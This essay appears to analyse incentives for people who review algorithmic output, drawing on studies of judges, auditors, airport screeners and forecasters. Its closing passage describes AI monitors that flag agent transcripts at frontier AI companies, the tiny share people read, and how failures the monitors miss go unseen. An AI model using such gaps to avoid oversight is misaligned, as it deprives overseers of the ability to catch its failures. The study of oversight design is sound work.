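In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual decisions soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. If judges overrode algorithms to impress an audience, public attention might have led to more overrides, but for this type of recommendation it led to fewer.

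According to the appendix by Angelova and colleagues, the study compared 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who did not, across 38,953 cases before and after the vote. The election changed when judges followed the algorithm's advice, but both groups overrode it in 23% of cases over the whole period.

The result cannot isolate the effect of scrutiny, because the election also put the judges' jobs at risk. An opponent can campaign on a crime committed by someone the judge released, but voters never learn which detained defendants would have behaved well. A judge who wanted to look tough would detain more high-risk people even without an algorithm. Since the algorithm recommended detention for these defendants, the data cannot show whether judges became tougher or chose to follow its recommendations more often.

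If judges only wanted to look tough, we would expect them to also detain more people whom the algorithm recommends releasing. If they became stricter only when it recommended detention, they might be using its advice as cover, but they could want that cover because of the campaign. A court could separate the effect of scrutiny from that of re-election by publishing the override records of randomly chosen judges whose jobs do not depend on voters.

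Interviews give some support to the idea that judges use risk scores as cover for their decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in four large American criminal courts cited the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which helped them cope with heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. A judge who cites the score only when it supports detention may appear to follow the algorithm in those cases while ignoring it in others.

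### When following the algorithm is safer

A recommendation can also protect judges who want to be lenient. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky law of June 2011 that recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In the preceding months, 90% of defendants had such scores, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail.

A score of 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high risk, so people just below the line began to get a lenient recommendation, while people with nearly identical scores just above it got none. Lenient decisions became more common only for people below the line, by 30% to 40% according to Albright and by 50% according to McKay. The law did not change the scores, which supports Albright's view that judges were responding to a lower risk of blame.

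*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research showing that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants.

In some public systems, officials rarely change the algorithm's result. Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups that received different kinds of help. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The explanations included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. In Spain, a police system called VioGén assesses the danger of further domestic violence. Officers kept the risk level it calculated in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the research group Eticas.

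These figures show that officials with the legal power to override a system do not necessarily use it often. Whether they were too passive depends on how often the system was wrong, which the figures do not measure. The low rates are evidence against the idea that reviewers generally feel compelled to change something.

Some employers penalise staff for disagreeing with an algorithm. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth that used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation. According to internal documents and former employees, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who strayed further risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The company said the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage.

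Staff under such a limit have a reason to follow the algorithm even when they know something it doesn't. Almog's annotators on Upwork, who feared looking dependent on AI, had the opposite incentive. Being observed may therefore lead officials to override less if a manager counts their overrides, or more if an inspector treats agreement as neglect. If voters notice only crimes by people a judge has released, the judge has a reason to choose detention whatever the algorithm recommends.

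An official can also face two audiences with incompatible demands. For example, an agency might discipline staff who override more than 1% of decisions, while an outside inspector suspects rubber-stamping at any rate below 5%. No override rate will satisfy both, and neither threshold measures whether the overrides were correct. Staff will probably side with whoever can do them more harm, usually the employer, unless the inspector's findings put the employer at risk.

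## Ways to pay, score and constrain reviewers

An organisation can discourage needless changes without knowing why reviewers make them. It can penalise reviewers more for wrong changes, or reward them less for all changes.

### What a wrong intervention has to cost

Suppose a reviewer gains b from each intervention. The organisation checks interventions with probability v and charges the reviewer k for each one it finds to be wrong. A reviewer who thinks a change has probability q of being right expects to gain b and lose v(1 − q)k, so intervening pays when

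q > 1 − b/(vk).

If the organisation checks one case in ten and wants reviewers to intervene only when they are more likely right than wrong, the penalty (k) has to be 20 times the gain from intervening (b). A penalty of 100b raises the required likelihood of being right to 90%, while one of 10b or less has no effect, because reviewers then gain from even the most doubtful change. If the penalty only takes back the gain (k = b), intervening always pays, leaving aside the effort it takes. Medicare's recovery auditors, who return their fee when a provider wins an appeal, are in nearly this position.

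The gain b may be reputation rather than money, as it was for the annotators who followed AI less when an evaluator was watching. An organisation will rarely know how large such a gain is, so it can't calculate the exact penalty. But if it halves b, it also halves the penalty it needs.

A penalty on wrong interventions alone invites over-reliance, since a reviewer who accepts everything unread never pays it. Missed errors therefore have to cost something too. If the reviewer pays m for each missed error that a check finds, and the organisation checks accepted items at the same rate v, intervening pays when

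q > (k − b/v)/(k + m).

With one case in ten checked, k must now exceed m by 20b for the threshold to be one half. If reviewers gain nothing from the act of intervening, the threshold is k/(k + m). It then equals the break-even precision from the first section, S/(S + L), if the organisation sets the two penalties in proportion to the harm done by spoiled decisions and missed errors.

The organisation can penalise reviewers for missed errors only if somebody checks what they accepted. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a protocol for this in the training of AI auditors. A judge, who may be a person, sees every answer the auditor flags as wrong and a random share of the rest, so an auditor can't avoid checks by flagging nothing. The organisation can also use the random sample to estimate the total number of missed errors. If a reviewer accepts 900 items and the judge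 finds 3 errors in a random 90 of them, the reviewer probably missed about 30 errors in total.

### Paying for accuracy

The simplest scheme pays reviewers for final answers that turn out to be right, so changing an answer earns nothing in itself. Recent trials with AI give it limited support. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a bonus for accuracy among people who rated items with and without AI help. Without help, raters offered the bonus were right 68.9% of the time and the others 67.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. With either of two kinds of AI help, raters offered the bonus did slightly worse than the others, but again the difference was not significant. The bonus also did not reduce over-reliance on the AI. Perhaps the raters were already trying hard and lacked the knowledge to do better.

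A different bonus worked better in an experiment by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*. They argue that people over-rely on AI partly because thinking takes effort. Suppose a right answer earns 6p and working it out costs the equivalent of 1p in effort. The person then does better by accepting the AI's answer, even if their own would be up to 17 percentage points more likely to be right.

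In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. For each one they could accept an AI's answer or work it out themselves. Everyone could see how confident the AI was, and everyone could earn at most £1.80, but the researchers divided the money in three ways:

| Scheme | Any right answer | Extra for a right answer worked out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None |
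| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low |

The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results, but the fixed bonus led people to pursue the extra money at the expense of performance. This may be because the fixed bonus could make working alone pay more even when the AI's advice was better. For example, someone who is 50% sure of their own answer, when the AI's confidence is 90%, expects 3p from working alone and 2.7p from accepting the AI's answer. A reputation for independence might similarly reward people for ignoring better advice. Neither bonus rewarded disagreement itself, because people received it even when their own answer matched the AI's.

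Paying reviewers for accuracy gives them little reason to be careful when the AI is rarely wrong, because careful review then seldom changes what they earn. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it can lead a rational manager to delay adopting better AI, do without human review, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

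Yin, Su and Li (2026) work out in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* how fast the pay that reviewers need rises as the AI gets more accurate. In a simple version of their model, catching a share e of the AI's errors takes the reviewer effort worth e²/2 dollars per item, so catching half of them takes 12.5 cents' worth. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the company pays R dollars per correct item, the reviewer does best by choosing e = pR. To get reviewers to catch half of the errors, the company has to pay $5 per correct item when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $50 at 1% and $500 at 0.1%.

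Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends only on accuracy and can't fall below zero, better-designed rules can slow this growth but not stop it. Their proof covers bonuses for reaching a target, spot checks of ordinary items and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers.

Paying reviewers for accuracy also doesn't discourage needless but harmless changes. If a translator replaces "start" with "activate", the sentence is correct before and after, so the translator loses only the time spent on the edit.

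### Planting known errors and known-correct items

Yin and colleagues propose that the company replace a small share of the AI's outputs with wrong ones and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. Reviewers don't know which outputs are planted, so they have to examine everything. In the example above, planting errors in 5% of items and paying $10 for each correction would lead reviewers to catch half of all errors, however accurate the AI was. The bonuses would average 25 cents per item.

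The company can make an item with a known mistake by altering a correct output or by reusing a mistake the AI once made. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers but may not resemble natural mistakes. Old mistakes are realistic, but the company needs a stock of them.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on opinion-poll and protein data, where it cost 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for the same statistical precision. But they assumed that reviewers would respond to pay as the model predicts, so the savings are not evidence of how people behave.

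Paying bonuses only for catching planted errors also rewards reviewers for being suspicious. In a yes-or-no task, a reviewer who reversed every decision would collect every bonus. The company therefore has to include items it knows are correct and charge reviewers for changing them to wrong answers.

Both rates matter because a reviewer who catches most errors can still spoil more decisions than they repair. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and changes 5 of 50 known-correct items (10%). If the AI is wrong in only 2% of ordinary cases, this reviewer would repair 16 decisions in every 1,000 and spoil 98.

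Airports have long experience with planted errors. Software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells security officers at once whether an item they report was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

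Officers who found more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests. Each standard deviation of improvement on the fakes was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But officers found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fakes, so the score overstates how well they would detect a real threat.

Scoring a reviewer fairly takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per officer were enough to compare officers roughly, at least while officers were missing more than a tenth of them. The airport added fakes to about 2.9% of bags, so an officer had to screen about 3,400 bags to see 100 fakes. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need more reliable scores. In the last six months of the study, no officer had seen enough fakes for a score that met the highest reliability standard the researchers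 considered.

That was partly because officers' scores had risen and become too similar to tell apart. The officers may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the fakes, since the airport was required to replace only some of the images each year. In earlier research at an international airport, officers thought about a third of the fakes looked unrealistic. Officers can also become too relaxed after the software announces that a suspicious bag contains no fake, although the bag may contain a real bomb.

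The airport's system measured missed threats but not false alarms. It recorded how many ordinary bags officers rejected, but many of the rejected bags contained too much liquid or broke another rule, so a rejection was not necessarily a false alarm. Planting complete images of bags known to be harmless would allow the system to measure false alarms.

AI reviewers can respond abruptly to incentives. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts containing figures from company accounts, which it could look up one line at a time. In almost every review it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two close to the point where the costs stated in the instructions made checking worthwhile. In one experiment, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors there only when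 it hadn't looked up such a line. People may change their effort more gradually, but a company that uses AI reviewers should test them at the error rate they will face in practice.

### Re-checking auditors in Gujarat

Where an organisation can't plant known items, it can have someone independent repeat part of the review. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this as part of a larger reform in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but independent teams who visited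 the same factories found that only 56% were.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system:

- They allocated an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

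Under the new system, auditors were 81% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution for the factories under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. These factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The cuts came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

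Because every factory in the group received the whole package, Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but this comparison over time was not part of the randomised experiment.

The reform corrected under-reporting, which is the opposite of inventing faults. Auditors had under-reported because a factory would not rehire an auditor who found too much. Random assignment and central payment removed that pressure. These measures would do much less to restrain a reviewer who wants to look useful, because most organisations already assign and pay their own reviewers, and the reviewer still gains from visible changes. They would help where the person under review can choose the reviewer, or where reviewers earn a share of what they find.

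Back-checks and accuracy pay should carry over better, because a second measurement can reveal an invented fault as easily as a hidden one. Under the new system, the Gujarat auditors did not start overreporting violations. They reported about 67% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 62% in the back-checks. However, the pay formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low. A company that scores reviewers should therefore count needless changes and missed errors separately.

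Pollution is also easier to re-measure than most of what reviewers judge. A second translator may dislike an edit that the first was right to make. A back-check of such work needs agreed standards and probably more than one checker. Otherwise reviewers will learn to guess what the checkers think, as moderators do when they are scored on agreement with auditors.

India has since adopted national rules that assign registered auditors at random, in force from 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

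### Asking for reasons

Requiring reviewers to write down a reason for each change makes trivial changes less attractive, because writing the reason takes time. The OTexts textbook recommends that forecasters document and justify their adjustments, as a guard against unnecessary ones. But if reviewers have to give reasons only for changes, accepting everything becomes the easy option.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) avoided this imbalance in *Think Before You Accept* by asking for reasons both for accepting and for rejecting a suggestion. Students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had deliberately made four of them flawed. One cited a theory with invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. The main comparison covered 129 students, some of whom had to justify each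 decision.

| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

The average student made about 5.8 good decisions out of eight when giving reasons, compared with 4.6 otherwise. Asking for reasons made the students more selective about advice, not just more reluctant to accept it, although many of their reasons were superficial.

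The students were working on their own text, and accepting a suggestion meant changing it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that requiring people to give reasons reduces uncritical acceptance of AI, but only indirect evidence that it would stop a reviewer from altering good output. It also covered only one classroom exercise, and people who have to justify hundreds of decisions a day may start pasting in the same sentence each time.

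Reviewers who want to look useful could even welcome the chance to explain their changes. An organisation can limit this by checking whether the changes made for each stated reason improve results. If adjustments that planners attribute to promotions improve the forecast and those they attribute to "market feel" do not, the company can stop accepting "market feel" as a reason. Planners at the British companies wrote their notes too inconsistently for such a test, so a short list of standard reasons would probably work better than a blank box.

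### Setting a minimum for intervening

An organisation can also tell reviewers to change an output only when the fault is large enough or they are sure enough of it. Software can easily enforce a minimum size for changes, but this blocks small changes that are right. Among the British manufacturers, cancelling the smallest half of adjustments made forecasts worse. A minimum also gives planners a reason to exaggerate, because one who wants to raise a forecast by 6% can get past a 10% minimum by entering 10%.

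A minimum level of confidence fits the incentive calculation better, since q is the reviewer's confidence that the change is right. Nobody else can observe that confidence directly, so the organisation has to check whether changes that reviewers call 90% certain are right about 90% of the time. Instead of relying on the reviewer's confidence, it can use a prediction of each change's value, as Zalando could with its managers' discounts, or direct reviewers to items the AI is unsure about, as Holstein and colleagues did with their targeted bonus.

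Football has the best-known confidence rule. A video assistant referee (VAR) watches replays of important incidents and should intervene only if the referee on the pitch has made a "clear and obvious error". Replays can reveal a slight fault in many decisions, so without the rule the VAR could interrupt the game constantly.

The rule may have loosened in practice. In 2026, ten years after the first trials, football's lawmakers announced a two-year review of VAR. STV News reported that some fans feel it has become "too forensic" and moved away from clear mistakes. Their complaints don't measure a change, but they fit what we would expect from the experiments with coloured dots. If referees make fewer glaring errors, or the VAR catches them all, smaller ones may begin to look clear and obvious.

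The lawmakers have also widened the range of decisions that a VAR may check. IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* adds red cards that result from a clearly incorrect second yellow card, and cards shown to the wrong player. Competitions may also let the VAR correct a corner kick, but only if the mistake is clear and the correction doesn't delay the restart. The new checks mostly keep the demanding standard of proof, but they will still produce more interventions.

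A league could check whether its video referees' standard for overturning decisions has changed by showing them the same set of old incidents every season, mixed in with new ones. If they would overturn more of the old decisions than before, their threshold has fallen. Companies could do the same with old forecasts, translations or moderated posts, as long as reviewers don't recognise them.

### Separating required changes from optional ones

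Reviewers can express a preference without forcing it on anyone if they label each change as required or optional. In code review, a reviewer might mark fixing the crash for customers with no orders as required and renaming "average_order" to "mean_order" as optional, so the author could ignore the rename. In translation, the company could count only the required edits when it scores or retrains the system.

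Labels don't stop reviewers from making trivial comments, and they may encourage more by making such comments feel harmless. They also work only while reviewers have no reason to mislabel. If a manager measures contribution by counting required changes, reviewers can label their preferences as required. Someone else would then have to classify a sample of the changes without seeing the labels, as the translation researchers did with edits.

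There seems to be no randomised trial of such labels. A company could run one by letting half of its teams use them, then comparing how many optional changes authors make, how long reviews take and how many serious defects get through.

### Keeping override rates from evaluators

An organisation can reduce what reviewers gain by being seen to intervene, instead of raising the penalty for a wrong intervention. The best evidence for this is Almog's experiments, in which people were more accurate when they did not expect anyone to look at how often they followed the AI.

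Almog reports that in the experiment with the video call, people did not spend more time deciding whether to change their answers when they expected their AI use to be reviewed. Hiding how often they followed the AI therefore probably wouldn't have reduced their effort much.

In the Upwork experiment, the evaluator still had an accuracy score. If an organisation hides override rates and measures nothing else, it can't tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything unread. It would do better to show evaluators how each reviewer did on planted errors and known-correct items, and to let a separate quality team see individual override rates. Managers could still see the override rate for a whole department, which would alert them if the AI suddenly got worse. The organisation would keep full records for regulators, who may want to know what each reviewer did.

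Hiding the rate would solve only part of the problem. Annotators performed worse than the AI, and most of that gap remained when their AI use was private. Reviewers who edit to feel useful would also still have a reason to edit if nobody else saw the rate.

### Reviewing a sample, or nothing

If the reviewer does more harm than good, the organisation can remove the review. The reviewer in the first section's table fixed 4 errors per 1,000 decisions by a 99% accurate system and spoiled 42 correct ones. Keeping that reviewer makes sense only if a missed error does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a spoiled decision. That probably isn't true of routine product descriptions, but it may be true of cancer scans, where the organisation would do better to reduce the false alarms than to remove the review.

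An average can also hide the most important failures. Years of forecasts may show that planners add nothing in normal months, yet one planner who notices an extra zero in an order could save more money than all the needless adjustments cost. The organisation also loses the reviewers' private information and, over time, people who can do the work without the system.

Reviewing only a random sample is a compromise that reduces the opportunities for needless changes. It may also reduce the motive, because the reviewer's job is to estimate an error rate, and finding no errors in 500 cases is a useful result. The law sometimes rules out sampling, since under the British regulator's draft guidance spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement in significant decisions about people.

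Samples can measure common errors well but often miss rare ones. Suppose an AI handles 100,000 cases a month and 20 of them go disastrously wrong. Someone who reviews a random 1% has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20. If the sample of 1,000 contains no disasters, the true number could still plausibly be as high as 300. Because nobody reviews the other 99% of cases, almost all of the disasters go uncorrected even when the sample reveals that they happen.

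Organisations can improve on a random sample by having software choose which cases people see. AI companies already do this with their internal agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. AI then filters these further, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human staff therefore review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less.

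Under such a system, people can spend their time on the most suspicious cases, but they never see a failure that the monitors don't recognise. Adding a random sample of unflagged cases could expose such failures, but the sample would have to be large. If one transcript in a million contained a failure that the monitors missed, a person who read 50 random transcripts a week would come across one about every 385 years. Planting known failures among the transcripts would test the monitors much faster, but only for the kinds of failure that people have already thought of.
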